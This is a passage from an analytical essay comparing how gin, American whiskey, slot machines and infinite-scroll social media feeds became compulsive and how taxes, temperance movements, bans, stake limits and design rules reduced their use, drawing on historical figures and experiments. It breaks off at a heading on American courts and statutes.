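In 1825, Parliament cut the duty on spirits in England by nearly 40 percent to reduce smuggling. Consumption rose sharply, which suggests that the English had not simply lost their taste for gin. Part of the recorded increase may have come from people switching from smuggled spirits to legal ones. But publicans also began building gin palaces, with large glass fronts, gas lighting and elaborate decoration, and they would hardly have spent so much without expecting more customers.

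Even after this revival, the average Londoner drank at most about two-thirds as much gin as in the 1740s. London as a whole drank about as much in 1840 as in 1743, but Greater London's population had grown from roughly 675,000 in 1750, by an estimate that *Faith in Numbers* cites, to well over a million in 1840.

Gin drinking stayed under control for about seventy years, then partly rebounded when the price fell. This is good evidence that high prices, whether caused by taxes or bad harvests, had done much to restrain it. Customs may have changed too, but not enough to prevent the rebound.

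### Cheap whiskey in the United States

Colonial Americans drank with every meal. Local custom kept their drinking under control, according to *Alcohol and Public Policy* (Aaron and Musto, 1981). Authorities gave tavern licences to men of good standing, who had to provide food and lodging and were expected to watch over their customers. Cheap rum weakened this system early in the eighteenth century. As the price of rum fell and illegal selling spread, Boston officials began licensing the illegal sellers, and the number of licences rose from 72 in 1702 to 155 in 1732.

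Whiskey replaced rum during and after the Revolutionary War, when a British blockade cut off molasses and rum. Farmers who settled Kentucky and Ohio grew more corn than they could sell nearby. A packhorse could carry four bushels of grain over the mountains, or the whiskey made from twenty-four. The number of distilleries rose from 2,579 in 1792 to 14,191 in 1810 (White 2014, *The New Republic on a Binge*). Congress repealed its tax on whiskey in 1802. By the 1820s whiskey cost 25 cents a gallon and was cheaper than beer, wine, coffee, tea or milk.

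As in England, much of the drinking moved to a new kind of place, the grogshop, which sold drink but offered neither food nor lodging. The older rules did apply to grogshops, but sellers regularly ignored the laws on opening hours and sales to minors.

Estimates of how much Americans drank in the early nineteenth century depend on whether children are counted. *Alcohol in America* (Rorabaugh, 1991) gives more than seven gallons of pure alcohol a year in 1830 for every person over fifteen. *Historical Note on Temperance Reform in the Early 19th Century* (Larkin) gives almost four gallons of pure alcohol a year for the late 1820s, counting everyone. Both figures can be right, since nearly half of Americans were children.

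Mixing figures for the whole population with figures for people of drinking age creates false trends. White lists 2.2 gallons in 1792, 4.2 in 1810 and 7.1 in 1830, which suggests that drinking more than tripled, but the 7.1 covers only people of drinking age. Reason's *Our Drunken Founders* (2010) gives a consistent series from the historians Mark Lender and James Martin, in which consumption among people aged 15 or older rose 22 percent, from 5.8 gallons in 1790 to 7.1 in 1810, and stayed there until at least 1830.

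Consumption of spirits alone rose much faster. *Empire of Liberty* (Wood 2009) puts it at two and a half gallons a person in 1790 and almost five in 1820. Since total alcohol consumption rose far less, Americans must have been switching from weaker drinks as well as drinking more. The 1820 figure is more than twice what English adults drank at the height of the gin craze, even though the American average includes children. All these numbers are approximate, and Aaron and Musto mention estimates for spirits as high as ten gallons.

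### Why Americans started drinking less

By the 1840s Americans were drinking less than half as much as before, Larkin reports. In 1850 people of drinking age each consumed about 2.1 gallons of pure alcohol, roughly 70 percent less than in 1830, according to Ohio State University's *U.S. Consumption of Beverage Alcohol*. Consumption has never returned to its level before 1820.

Laws did not start the decline in American drinking. Thacher argues in *How Law Shapes Policing* that until the 1830s American rules on alcohol aimed to prevent disorder, not to reduce drinking. In 1838 campaigners petitioned six state legislatures for restrictions, and over the next 17 years most states passed some. Several set minimum purchases too large for anyone to buy a single drink. The minimum in Massachusetts was 15 gallons, and crowds nearly rioted when officers arrested grogshop owners. Thirteen states banned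 hard liquor between 1851 and 1855. Sellers in Maine evaded the ban by charging a high price for a pickle or a piece of cheese and giving away a drink with it. Only five of the thirteen states were still dry in 1863, yet national consumption stayed far below its old peak. The laws of 1838 and after may have helped with the later part of the decline, but there is little sign that prohibition kept drinking down.

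The temperance movement is a better candidate because its growth fits the timing. Clergymen founded a national society in 1826, and within three years 100,000 people had pledged to give up hard liquor. By 1835 the number was 1.5 million, out of a population of 13 million.

Even so, pledges alone can't account for the decline, so people who never signed must also have cut down. In the late 1820s the American Temperance Society estimated that three million men drank 60 million gallons of hard liquor a year, while nine million women and children drank 12 million, according to The New Republic's *Nation of Sots*. That is 20 gallons a man, or nearly half a pint a day. If all 1.5 million people who had signed by 1835 had been men who drank the male average and then never touched spirits again, consumption would have fallen by 30 million gallons out of 72 million, or about 42 percent. The actual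 reduction from pledges must have been smaller, because some signers were women, some had been light drinkers and some broke the pledge.

A change in social norms would explain that. Before the movement, hardly anyone abstained, and refusing a drink was bad manners or even an insult. A pledge gave people a respectable reason to refuse, and once enough neighbours had signed, a host could no longer assume that every guest would drink. Larkin says most New England communities became sharply divided between drinkers and non-drinkers. Some temperance societies also offered a social life without alcohol, with outings, insurance schemes and children's marching bands, which partly replaced what people had gone to the grogshop for.

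Religion supplied a motive and much of the organisation. The 1826 society spread its message through a network of ministers, and many reformers came to see drinking as a sin. But religion is only part of the explanation. In 1785 Benjamin Rush, a physician and signer of the Declaration of Independence, had published a tract that described habitual drunkenness as an addiction to spirits. It went through 200,000 copies in the first three decades of the nineteenth century and inspired farmers in New York State to found an early temperance society in 1808. Rush's followers also recommended beer and wine as substitutes. When radicals extended the pledge to those drinks in 1836, membership fell, with the societies in New York State losing 100,000 of their 220,000 members in three years.

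Employers, unlike preachers, could make sobriety a condition of work. *From Prohibition to Regulation* lists large employers, along with physicians and ministers, among the founders of the temperance movement. The New Republic describes factory owners who told their workmen to stop drinking and had to stop too, to set an example, and railways that hired only abstainers as locomotive engineers. This must have mattered a lot in factory towns. But most Americans still worked on farms, and railways employed few people before 1840, so employers can't have caused most of a nationwide decline in drinking.

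Geography doesn't separate these causes very well. Larkin says the campaign was most successful in New England and New York, which supports the view that temperance societies made a difference. But New England was also an early centre of factory work, so the same pattern would appear if employers had been responsible. The price of whiskey might also have mattered. Better transport gave western farmers other ways to sell their corn, and yearly whiskey prices from the 1830s would help show whether drink became more expensive as a result.

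Aaron and Musto think the temperance movement probably accelerated the decline, though they find it difficult to say how much of the decline it caused, since drinking habits were also changing for unrelated reasons. That seems right, and perhaps a little cautious. Whiskey had been very cheap just before the decline began, state laws came later, and the movement was growing rapidly as drinking fell. However, it never won over the urban poor.

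National Prohibition (1920–1933) complicates any general conclusion about law. It fed organised crime, which is Courtwright's objection to blanket prohibitions, but it also reduced drinking. According to American Heritage, people of drinking age averaged 2.6 gallons of pure alcohol a year between 1906 and 1910 and 0.97 in 1934, just after repeal, and did not return to the earlier level until 1971. The Depression must explain part of the drop, and drinking had already begun to fall in the 1910s under state laws and wartime restrictions. Skeptic's *Did Prohibition Really Work?* attributes repeal mainly to the Depression and argues that Prohibition kept drinking down long after it ended. Unlike the gin act of 1736, Prohibition began with wide public support and closed nearly all of the legal industry.

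### Six dates for gin and whiskey

| | Gin in England | Whiskey in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1690, when Parliament opened up distilling | 1780s, as whiskey replaced rum |
| Mass use | 1720s | about 1800 |
| First public alarm | 1721 | 1785 |
| First binding rule | 1729 | 1838 |
| Peak use | 1743 | about 1830 |
| Lasting decline | 1752, partly reversed after 1825 | early 1830s |

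Several of these dates are debatable. Both countries had spirits long before the first date in the table. Rush's tract of 1785 was about spirits in general, and widespread alarm over whiskey came only around 1825. The American date for the first rule leaves out the old tavern laws, which did not aim to reduce drinking, and the whiskey tax of the 1790s, which Congress passed to raise money. American consumption seems to have been about as high in 1810 as in 1830, so the peak was more of a plateau.

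On these dates, the time from mass use to lasting decline was about 30 years in both England and the United States, compared with about 56 for the American cigarette. The delay before harm appears probably explains some of the difference, because drunkenness, unlike lung cancer, is visible the same evening. As with cigarettes, the date of the first binding rule is a poor guide to the timing of the rest of the process. In England the rule came more than twenty years before the lasting decline, and in the United States several years after the decline had begun.

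## Slot machines and rules overtaken by redesign

Slot machines changed a great deal, unlike gin and whiskey, which hardly changed while legislators worked out how to restrict them. By the early 1950s Americans had more or less confined the mechanical slot machine to Nevada. Manufacturers then rebuilt it around computers and video screens, and state governments that wanted revenue legalised it again.

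### Why unpredictable rewards keep people playing

Slot machines pay out on roughly a variable-ratio schedule, meaning that rewards come after an unpredictable number of actions. Ferster and Skinner (1957), in *Schedules of Reinforcement*, studied such schedules with hungry pigeons that pecked a key for grain. A bird that pecks faster also eats more often, so fast pecking might simply be a response to more food. To rule that out, they linked two pigeons' boxes. The lead pigeon got grain after a varying number of pecks. Each time it did, the apparatus also made grain available for the linked pigeon's next peck, however many pecks that bird had already made. Both birds could eat equally often, but only the lead pigeon could get food sooner by pecking faster.

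By the fourth session the lead pigeon was pecking two to three times a second, and the linked pigeon slightly less than once. A second pair didn't repeat the result. Its lead pigeon slowed so much that it failed to complete the longest requirement, 1,980 pecks, in the last four hours of a session. Later experimenters linked more pairs and found the difference in every one.

Unpredictability matters too. When Ferster and Skinner switched a bird from an average of 360 pecks per reward to exactly 360, it began to pause for long periods after eating. In its third session on the fixed number, it pecked only 250 times in the final 70 minutes. The long pauses stopped after they restored the varying number. On the fixed schedule, a bird that has just eaten is always 360 pecks from its next meal, whereas on the varying schedule the next peck might bring food.

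*Resistance to Extinction*, a psychology course text, explains that animals also persist longer after rewards stop if they were used to getting them only some of the time. The usual explanation is that an animal rewarded every time notices the change at once, while one used to long gaps can't tell whether the rewards have ended or this is just another gap. One of Ferster and Skinner's pigeons, which had been getting grain every 173 pecks on average, pecked about 5,000 more times at its usual rate after the grain stopped. Ferster and Skinner still called this fairly rapid, because a bird that had been fed at varying time intervals pecked 18,000 times before giving up. Variable-ratio schedules, like the first pigeon's, stand out more for how fast animals respond than for how long they persist.

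Slot machines use a slightly different schedule from Ferster and Skinner's laboratory one. Knapp (1997), in *Behaviorism and Public Policy*, points out that every spin has the same chance of winning, whereas on the laboratory schedule a reward becomes more likely as unrewarded responses add up. A gambler is therefore wrong to think a slot machine is "due" after a run of losses.

Slot machines went on sale more than thirty years before Skinner discovered the effects of intermittent reward around 1930. In 1953 he acknowledged that casino owners had long known how well it worked. He also believed that it explained the dedication of anglers, collectors and scientists. If so, unpredictable reward can't be enough to make a product compulsive, and the rest of the machine's design matters.

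### The mechanical machines

Coin-operated gambling machines spread through American saloons and cigar shops in the 1890s. Late in the decade Charles Fey, a San Francisco mechanic, built the Liberty Bell, which had three reels and paid out winnings automatically. A saloon keeper could run one without a dealer and with little supervision.

San Francisco banned slot machines in 1909 and California followed in 1911. Manufacturers were already redesigning the machines to get around such laws. Some disguised them as gum vending machines, which is where the cherries and other fruit symbols came from, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Your Book Review*, a reader's essay on the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll's study of machine gambling. Local bans were hard to enforce because factories in other states kept shipping replacements. In 1934 New York's mayor, Fiorello La Guardia, posed for photographers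 smashing confiscated machines with a sledgehammer. Florida legalised slot machines in 1935 and banned them again two years later.

In January 1951 Congress restricted the supply of gambling machines through the Johnson Act, which made it a federal crime to ship them into a state unless that state had passed a law to exempt itself. Much of the alarm behind the act was about the gangsters who profited from the machines. As with the early campaign against cigarettes, compulsive use was only part of the complaint.

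Nobody kept good counts of illegal slot machines, so it is hard to say how much their use fell. But Knapp describes the gambling market of the early 1950s as horse tracks and the first Nevada casinos, and casino gambling stayed within Nevada until the 1970s. Slot machines survived in a few other places, including parts of southern Maryland until 1968. Still, for about 25 years most Americans had to travel to play one legally, which counts as taming by confinement.

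### From reels to software

The first video slot machine appeared in Las Vegas in 1976, but a less visible change mattered more. A mechanical machine with three reels of 22 symbols each has 22 × 22 × 22, or 10,648, possible results. If one of them is the jackpot, it comes up about once in 10,648 spins, so the owner can't offer a prize much bigger than 10,000 times the stake without losing money.

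In 1984 Inge Telnaes patented a way around this limit. A computer draws a random number for each reel, and the number determines where the reel stops. Many numbers can lead to the same stop, so players can no longer work out the odds from the reel they see. Suppose the computer draws from 256 numbers and only one leads to the jackpot symbol. Three jackpot symbols then come up once in 256 × 256 × 256 spins, or about 16.8 million, on reels that still seem to have 22 equally likely stops. This let casinos offer enormous jackpots without paying back a larger share of stakes.

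The same method produces near misses. On a reel with 22 equally likely symbols, the jackpot symbol lands just above or below the winning line twice as often as on it. If the designer assigns 20 of the 256 numbers to each neighbouring stop, the jackpot symbol lands just above or below the line 40 times as often as on it. In 1989 Nevada's regulators banned one manufacturer's software that first selected a loss and then displayed it as a near miss, but they continued to allow virtual reels, which have much the same effect through weighting.

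Video machines also let people bet on dozens of lines at once. A player who stakes 50 cents across 50 lines and wins back 20 cents has lost 30 cents, but the machine still produces the lights and sounds of a win. Researchers call these results losses disguised as wins. Buttons replaced levers and cards replaced coins, which removed the pauses when a player might have thought about stopping. According to Astral Codex Ten, video screens and buttons made games three to four times faster, and the manufacturer Bally aimed for a game every 3.5 seconds.

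Schüll spent about fifteen years studying these changes in Las Vegas and published the results as *Addiction by Design* in 2012. The designers and managers she interviewed wanted to maximise "time on device", since a customer who plays steadily for hours is worth more than one who bets heavily and leaves. Many of the heavy players she met were playing to stay in what they called "the zone", a state in which they noticed only the screen, and weren't trying to win. Some disliked winning because it broke their rhythm, and some jammed the buttons down so that the machine would play by itself. One woman spent four days in a casino trying to lose all her money, then found three nickels in her bedroom and drove back to lose those too.

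This is a good illustration of wanting without much liking, but the evidence comes from people in serious trouble in a city full of casinos, so it is weak evidence about occasional players. The American Gaming Association, which represents the industry, maintains that the problem lies in individuals, not the products. Schüll thinks addiction comes from the interaction between a person and a machine. That seems right, since most players don't end up like the woman with the nickels, but the design makes it easier for susceptible people to keep going.

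This would have mattered little outside Nevada if the states had kept their bans. The Johnson Act remained in force, but any state could opt out. During the recession of the early 1990s, many legislatures wanted money without raising taxes, and they found slot machines easier to approve than card tables, which had a worse reputation. By 1997, Knapp reports, 24 states had some form of casino gambling. Legal bets of all kinds had risen in two decades from under $20 billion a year to an estimated $500 billion. These figures exaggerate the growth in spending, because they are not adjusted for inflation and they count winnings again each time a player bets them, but the growth was still very large.

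### What faster play costs

A player's expected loss per hour is the stake multiplied by the number of games per hour and the house edge, which is the share of each stake that the machine keeps on average. One game every 3.5 seconds is about 1,030 an hour. If video play is about three and a half times as fast as mechanical play, the older machine ran roughly 300 games an hour. The table uses a house edge of 8 percent throughout.

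| Machine | Stake per play | Plays per hour | Expected loss per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mechanical | $1 | 300 | $24 |
| Video | $1 | 1,030 | $82 |
| Video, 50 lines at one cent each | 50 cents | 1,030 | $41 |

At the same stake and edge, the video machine costs over three times as much per hour. Even a "penny" machine costs more than the mechanical dollar machine if the player bets on every line. These are averages, and a player's result in any one hour could be far better or worse.

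Experiments have given little support to the formula's suggestion that regulators could reduce losses by slowing the machines down. *The Impact of Speed of Play in Gambling on Psychological and Behavioural* reviews a trial in which slower machines made no significant difference to how long people played or how much they lost. In the same trial, people using machines with a maximum bet of $1 played for less time, made fewer bets and lost less. The trial included too few problem gamblers to show how they would respond, and players may behave better when researchers are watching. By contrast, *The Relationship Between Structural Game Characteristics and Gambling Behavior*, which used data from a whole population of gamblers, finds more bets in games with a lower maximum, so limiting one term of the formula can change the others.

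### Norway removes its machines

In 2001 Norway had about 19,000 slot machines, many of them in grocery stores, shopping centres and bus stations. More than 100 private companies ran them. As more people sought treatment for gambling problems, the government decided to give the state company Norsk Tipping a monopoly. The private companies fought this through three levels of Norwegian courts and lost. From July 2006, while the case was going on, the government allowed the machines to take only coins, not banknotes. It removed the machines altogether at the end of June 2007.

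Most of the replacements arrived from 2009 onward. There were about a fifth as many as the old machines, and players needed a personal card to use them. A central server recorded each player's losses and stopped play at a fixed limit. Players could also set lower limits or exclude themselves.

Engebø, Torsheim and Pallesen (2021), in *Regulatory Measures' Effect on Gambling Participation*, followed the results using telephone surveys of about 2,000 people a year. They estimate that 18.7 percent of Norwegians played slot machines in an average year between 2005 and 2007, compared with 1.5 percent between 2008 and 2013. The share barely rose afterwards. Calls to the national gambling helpline fell from 2,100 in 2005 to 657 in 2008.

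Some people switched to other forms of gambling. The share of people playing in bingo halls rose from 1.7 to 2.3 percent, the share using foreign gambling websites from 3.6 to 4.2 percent, and the share playing online casino-style games from 0.7 to 1.6 percent. These increases total about 2 percentage points, even with some people counted twice, compared with a fall of 17 points.

The figures for money lost are less favourable. In 2005 Norwegians lost 11.7 billion kroner on gambling, about 5.3 billion (45 percent) of it on slot machines. Total losses in 2008 were 7.9 billion, so losses on other gambling must have grown by about 1.5 billion. If all of that growth came from former slot players, they moved about 28 percent of their slot losses to other gambling, but some of the growth would presumably have happened anyway.

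These surveys have serious weaknesses. Only about 10 percent of the people selected in June 2010 took part, and there was no comparison group. Gambling participation also fell in Sweden and Denmark, which didn't remove their machines. But Sweden's decline was gradual, while Norway's was steepest around the two bans. A study that followed the same adults through 2007 also found that they gambled less and had fewer problems after the machines were removed. The ban on banknotes seems to have helped by itself. *Responsible product design to mitigate excessive gambling*, a review of research on product rules, reports that gambling problems fell among Norwegian adolescents after that ban, with the largest drop among the most frequent players.

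The improvement may not have lasted. The share of Norwegians with at least a moderate risk of gambling problems fell from 5.5 percent in 2005 to 3.0 percent in 2013, but was back at 4.5 percent in 2019. The surveys used somewhat different methods, so the rise may not be real. If it is, phones are a likely reason. Norway had kept its slot machines under control, but the share of gamblers who bet by mobile phone rose from 17 percent in 2015 to 49 percent in 2019.

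### Britain cuts the maximum stake

Fixed-odds betting terminals arrived in British betting shops around 2000. The Conversation's *Fixed odds betting terminal cap must be just the start of gambling* explains that a tax change in 2001 enabled bookmakers to offer virtual roulette, with customers betting on each spin as they would on a horse race. The crucial difference was that they could bet more often. A player could stake up to £100 every 20 seconds, according to the London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine's *Betting machine stakes cut to £2* (2018), while the next most popular machines had a maximum stake of £2.

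Someone who staked £100 on every spin would expect to lose £486 an hour, at 180 spins an hour and roulette's usual edge of 2.7 percent. Few people played like that, but the possibility was the main objection to the terminals. On 1 April 2019 the government cut the maximum stake to £2, which reduced the expected loss to less than £10 an hour.

Roulette on the terminals almost disappeared. *Industry Statistics* (2020), from Britain's Gambling Commission, put revenue from this category of game at £12.1 million in the following year, a fall of 99 percent. Revenue from category B3 games, which are mostly slots with a £2 limit, rose by 39.5 percent to £1.5 billion. Betting shops' total machine revenue fell by 41 percent, or £752 million. So shop customers switched to other games but lost much less overall.

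The machine counts exaggerate the shift from roulette to slots. Velvet Glove, Iron Fist's *FOBTs* (2022), a blog post by a critic of the cut, reports that roulette terminals in betting shops fell from 33,685 in 2017/18 to seven in 2021/22, while B3 machines rose from 31 to 24,339. But the old terminals had also offered B3 slots. The RPC, which reviews the British government's estimates of what regulations will cost, noted before the cut that about 30 percent of the terminals' revenue came from these slots.

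Online gambling is the bigger uncertainty. Its revenue grew by £426 million in the year after the cut, which would offset more than half of the betting shops' loss if it all came from former terminal users. It certainly didn't all come from them, because online casinos were expanding and had many other customers. But the critic's suspicion that some did is reasonable, given that online betting revenue had fallen the year before. Revenue from all gambling except lotteries fell by 4.5 percent. The pandemic then closed the shops, which made a clean comparison over several years impossible.

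We also don't know how many people the cut helped. The official estimate of problem gambling went from 0.5 percent of adults in 2018 to 0.3 percent in 2022, but the 2022 figure was based on 11 of the 4,018 people surveyed. The regulator collected detailed records of machine play from before and after the change, but its *Cross venue category B gaming machines data* warns against using them for a full evaluation, partly because they don't cover all machines.

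The new limit also left a fast game in place. British rules allow a B3 game every 2.5 seconds, or 1,440 an hour. At £2 a play and an edge of 8 percent, the expected loss is £230 an hour, less than half the old maximum for roulette but over twenty times the new one. The Gambling Commission's *National Strategic Assessment 2020* (2020) found that 96 percent of B3 sessions with losses of more than £1,000 lasted over an hour. Before the cut, roulette players could lose that much in minutes, so the lower limit at least gave players and shop staff more time to notice the losses.

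Evidence from elsewhere suggests that when a restriction makes gambling harder to reach, switching to other gambling is usually limited. *The effects of limiting access to gambling* (Buri, Karjalainen and colleagues, 2025) compared gambling before and after machines in Finland were closed and found limited substitution overall. But just reducing the number of machines may achieve nothing. When South Australia capped the number per venue, gambling revenue rose, and most gamblers who noticed the change said they gambled as much as before.

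### Does a redesign restart the lag?

| | Mechanical machines, United States | Video and computerised machines, United States | Betting terminals, Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sale | 1890s | 1976 | about 2000 |
| Mass use | 1900s | early 1990s | mid-2000s |
| First public alarm | 1900s | mid-1990s | by about 2008 |
| First binding rule | 1909 | 1989, on one kind of near miss | 2007, a £100 maximum stake |
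| Peak use | probably 1930s or 1940s | not yet clear | 2010s |
| Lasting decline | after 1951 | none so far | 2019 |

The dates for mass use are rough, and the alarms were rarely about the design itself. Americans had worried about gambling in general long before the 1990s. Gamblers Anonymous was founded in 1957, and psychiatrists recognised pathological gambling as a disorder in 1980. The date in the table is 1996, when Congress set up a national commission to study the spread of gambling.

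On these dates, mechanical slot machines took 40 to 50 years to go from mass use to lasting decline. Computerised machines have been in mass use in the United States for more than 30 years without a lasting decline. Treating all slot machines as a single product would give a lag of about 130 years so far, but would hide the quarter-century when the country had them mostly under control. Measuring the lag for nicotine involves the same choice, between counting only cigarettes and counting all inhaled nicotine.

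American states changed their minds because they wanted the revenue. Redesign was only part of the explanation: better machines brought in more money, but the law of 1951 applied to video machines too and would have kept them out of any state that didn't want them. Redesign had a greater effect on players' knowledge, which it made obsolete. Someone who had watched mechanical reels for years could form a fair idea of the odds, but the same experience was misleading on a virtual reel.

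The British terminals are a better example of a redesign that restarted the lag. Britain already limited gambling machines, but virtual roulette entered betting shops as a form of betting, and Britain did not bring its stakes into line with those on other machines until 2019. The internet had a similar effect on a larger scale. *High stakes*, a 2023 UK government policy paper, acknowledged that the main gambling law, passed in 2005, had relied on restricting the number and location of machines, and that constant online access had undermined this approach. Britain capped stakes on online slots only in 2025, six years after capping them on the terminals.

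But a redesign doesn't always restart the process. In the week the £2 limit took effect, the bookmakers Paddy Power and Betfred launched roulette-style games that it didn't cover, with maximum bets of £100 and £500. SBC News' *UKGC forces Paddy Power & Betfred to terminate new retail games* (2019) reports that both companies withdrew the games within days, after Britain's regulator intervened. By then the regulator was watching for evasion, and the public had been arguing about the terminals for a decade.

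The wording of a rule also affects how easily a company can design around it. A maximum stake limits only one of the factors that determine expected loss, so a manufacturer can still increase the speed of play or the house edge. Norway limits the loss itself, so a faster machine only brings the player to the limit sooner. The limit works because the card identifies the player and one company runs all the machines. But a Norwegian who reaches it can still open a foreign gambling website on a phone.

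## Infinite-scroll feeds and twenty years of response

Schüll, who studied slot machines in Las Vegas, began noticing some of their features in phone apps around the early 2010s. She lists four of them in NPR's *The surprising origin of 4 features that superglue kids* (2026). People use the apps alone, so nobody nearby prompts them to stop. The material never runs out, it arrives fast, and it keeps coming close to what they want. Feeds are harder to leave than slot machines because a gambler eventually runs out of money, while a feed takes only time and the user gets no signal when it has taken too much.

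### How a feed holds a user

When a page of search results ends, the reader has to click to see more. The click takes almost no effort, but it gives people a moment to ask themselves whether they want to go on. Infinite scroll removes that moment by loading the next batch before the reader reaches the bottom. Autoplay does the same for video by starting the next clip unless the viewer acts, so only stopping takes a decision. Notifications bring people back to the app after they have stopped, for example by telling them that someone has liked a photo.

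There is some direct evidence that these features matter. In *An Experimental Study of Netflix Use*, Schaffner and colleagues (2025) had 76 Netflix users turn off autoplay and found that they watched less per day and in shorter sessions. The study was small and looked at television series rather than feeds, but it changed only that feature.

Infinite scroll is not enough to make a feed endless. Someone who follows fifty friends will sooner or later have seen all their posts. The other requirement is a recommender, software that chooses what to show next and can draw on posts by strangers. In 2021 the *New York Times* published a simplified version of TikTok's scoring formula from an internal document. For each video, the system predicts how likely the user is to like it or comment on it and how long the user will watch. It multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

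score = (chance of a like × value of a like) + (chance of a comment × value of a comment) + (expected seconds watched × value of a second)

The published version also had a term for whether the user plays the video at all, but none for whether the user, on reflection, would rather be doing something else. If a like is worth 10 points, a comment 20 and each second watched 1, a pleasant video with a 10 percent chance of a like, a 1 percent chance of a comment and 15 expected seconds scores 1 + 0.2 + 15, or 16.2. An irritating one with a 2 percent chance of a like, a 10 percent chance of a comment and 25 expected seconds scores 0.2 + 2 + 25, or 27.2, so the feed shows it first. Every swipe, pause and replay then becomes data for the next prediction.

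*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's ranking chose for people with the most recent posts from accounts they followed. The ranking favoured angry political posts, and users did not prefer the political posts it selected.

Jonathan Morrow, a neuroscientist and psychiatrist at the University of Michigan, told NPR that apps work out what people want and then hold it back, showing them something close and a little later something closer. Companies may do this, but the simpler explanation is that apps predict people's preferences imperfectly. A very good video therefore turns up after an unpredictable number of mediocre ones, which is close to the variable-ratio schedule that kept Ferster and Skinner's pigeons pecking.

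### From search results to short video

People usually credit infinite scroll to Aza Raskin, who designed it in 2006 at Humanized, a small software company. He wanted to spare people from clicking to the next page, which he saw as a design failure. He later regretted it, and told the BBC in 2018 that people keep scrolling when their brains have no time to catch up with their impulses. He co-founded the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against such designs.

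Infinite scroll spread because it was convenient and easy to copy. Facebook launched its News Feed, a running list of friends' activity, in September 2006. By the early 2010s, Facebook, Twitter, Instagram and Pinterest all had feeds that loaded more posts as the user scrolled. Facebook began playing videos automatically in 2013, and Instagram replaced its chronological feed with a ranked one in 2016. TikTok, which reached most countries in 2017 and 2018, relied almost entirely on algorithmic recommendations, so new users could get an endless personal feed without following anyone. Instagram and YouTube copied TikTok's feed within about three years.

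### How much of the use is unwanted

Economists have tested whether people use feeds more than they want to. In *Digital Addiction*, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2022) recruited about 2,000 American adults with Android phones and tracked their use of Facebook, Instagram, Twitter, Snapchat, web browsers and YouTube for twelve weeks. They offered some participants, chosen at random, $2.50 for every hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Separately, they gave some participants an app for setting their own daily time limits, but did not pay them to use it.

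The payment cut use by 56 minutes a day, or 39 percent. Participants who had been paid still used the apps 19 minutes a day less than the others in the three weeks after the payments ended, and 12 minutes less in the three weeks after that, as one would expect if using the apps today makes people want them more tomorrow. The time limits are better evidence of compulsion, because people who were content with their use had no reason to restrict it. Participants with the time-limit app cut their use by 22 minutes a day, or 16 percent.

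From these results, the researchers used an economic model to estimate that self-control problems cause 31 percent of social media use. That is nearly twice the 16 percent reduction measured with the time limits, partly because participants could override them. The researchers recruited through social media advertisements during the pandemic, so the participants may have been unusually heavy users. Even so, the experiment is stronger evidence than anything available for gin or slot machines, because it shows people acting on a wish to use the product less.

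In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users $102 to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. This freed about an hour a day, and participants' reported well-being rose by 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. Participants also knew less about the news. Many continued to use Facebook less after the payments ended.

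A much larger pair of trials found smaller effects. In *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (2025), Allcott and colleagues studied more than 35,000 people before the 2020 election. Those who left Facebook for six weeks scored 0.06 standard deviations better on a measure of happiness, depression and anxiety than people who left for only one week. The difference for Instagram was 0.04. An election is a stressful time to be on social media, so the effect in an ordinary month could be even smaller.

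In *Blocking mobile internet on smartphones*, Castelo and colleagues (2025) asked 467 adults to block all internet access on their phones for two weeks while leaving calls and texts available. Well-being, mental health and attention all improved, and by more than in the deactivation trials. All the participants had volunteered, but only about a quarter kept the block on for at least ten of the fourteen days. Some of that failure must be due to compulsion, and some is due to people needing maps, tickets and banking.

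### Do feeds make adolescents mentally ill?

A product can be compulsive without making anyone ill, so the findings of the experiments on self-control don't depend on how this dispute is resolved. Legislators have justified nearly all of the laws as protection for children's mental health, so the case for those laws largely depends on the outcome.

The psychologist Jonathan Haidt made the best-known case against the platforms in *The Anxious Generation* (2024), arguing that smartphones and social media caused a sharp rise in adolescent depression from the early 2010s. In the CDC's surveys of American high school students, the share of girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness rose from 36 percent in 2011 to 57 percent in 2021. The timing fits his argument, but many other things changed in those years, and the 2021 survey took place during the pandemic.

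*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) provides stronger evidence. Facebook opened to American colleges in groups between 2004 and 2006, which made it possible to compare students at colleges that had just received it with students at colleges that had not. Its arrival worsened an index of mental health by 0.085 standard deviations, about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. Students did not choose when their college got Facebook, so the result cannot be explained by unhappy students choosing to use it more. However, Facebook then had no endless feed, and hardly anyone used it on a phone. If it did harm, it was probably by leading students to compare themselves with each other, which removing infinite scroll would not prevent.

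The correlation between adolescents' use of digital technology and their well-being is weak. *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use* (Orben and Przybylski, 2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that technology use accounted for at most 0.4 percent of the variation in well-being. Haidt and others object that this analysis combines television with Instagram and boys with girls, and that the link is stronger for girls who use social media heavily. But *Planned Social Media Ban and Depression and Anxiety in Adolescents* (Bilston, Brown and colleagues, 2026) notes that even reviews of reviews have found only small associations with social media specifically. A correlation also can't show whether scrolling makes adolescents unhappy or unhappy adolescents scroll more.

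Serious harm to a minority may not show up in an average. In *Adolescent Mental Health in the Age of Social Media*, Lim, Cheng and Lim (2026) conclude that the evidence doesn't support a simple screen-time model, and that risk has more to do with harmful content, compulsive use and the adolescent's own vulnerability. That seems the most reasonable reading. Gambling is similar in that a small share of players suffer most of the harm.

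Haidt has a good answer to the small experimental effects. He points out that the trials take one person at a time off a platform that all their friends still use. A girl who quits Instagram by herself may lose touch with her friends, but she may not if her whole class quits with her. Only a restriction that covers nearly everyone of the same age could test this. In addition, most of the experiments studied adults. So feeds probably harm some adolescents, and the average effect is probably small, but nobody has yet run an experiment that would settle whether removing feeds from a whole age group at once would have a larger effect.

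### American courts and statutes

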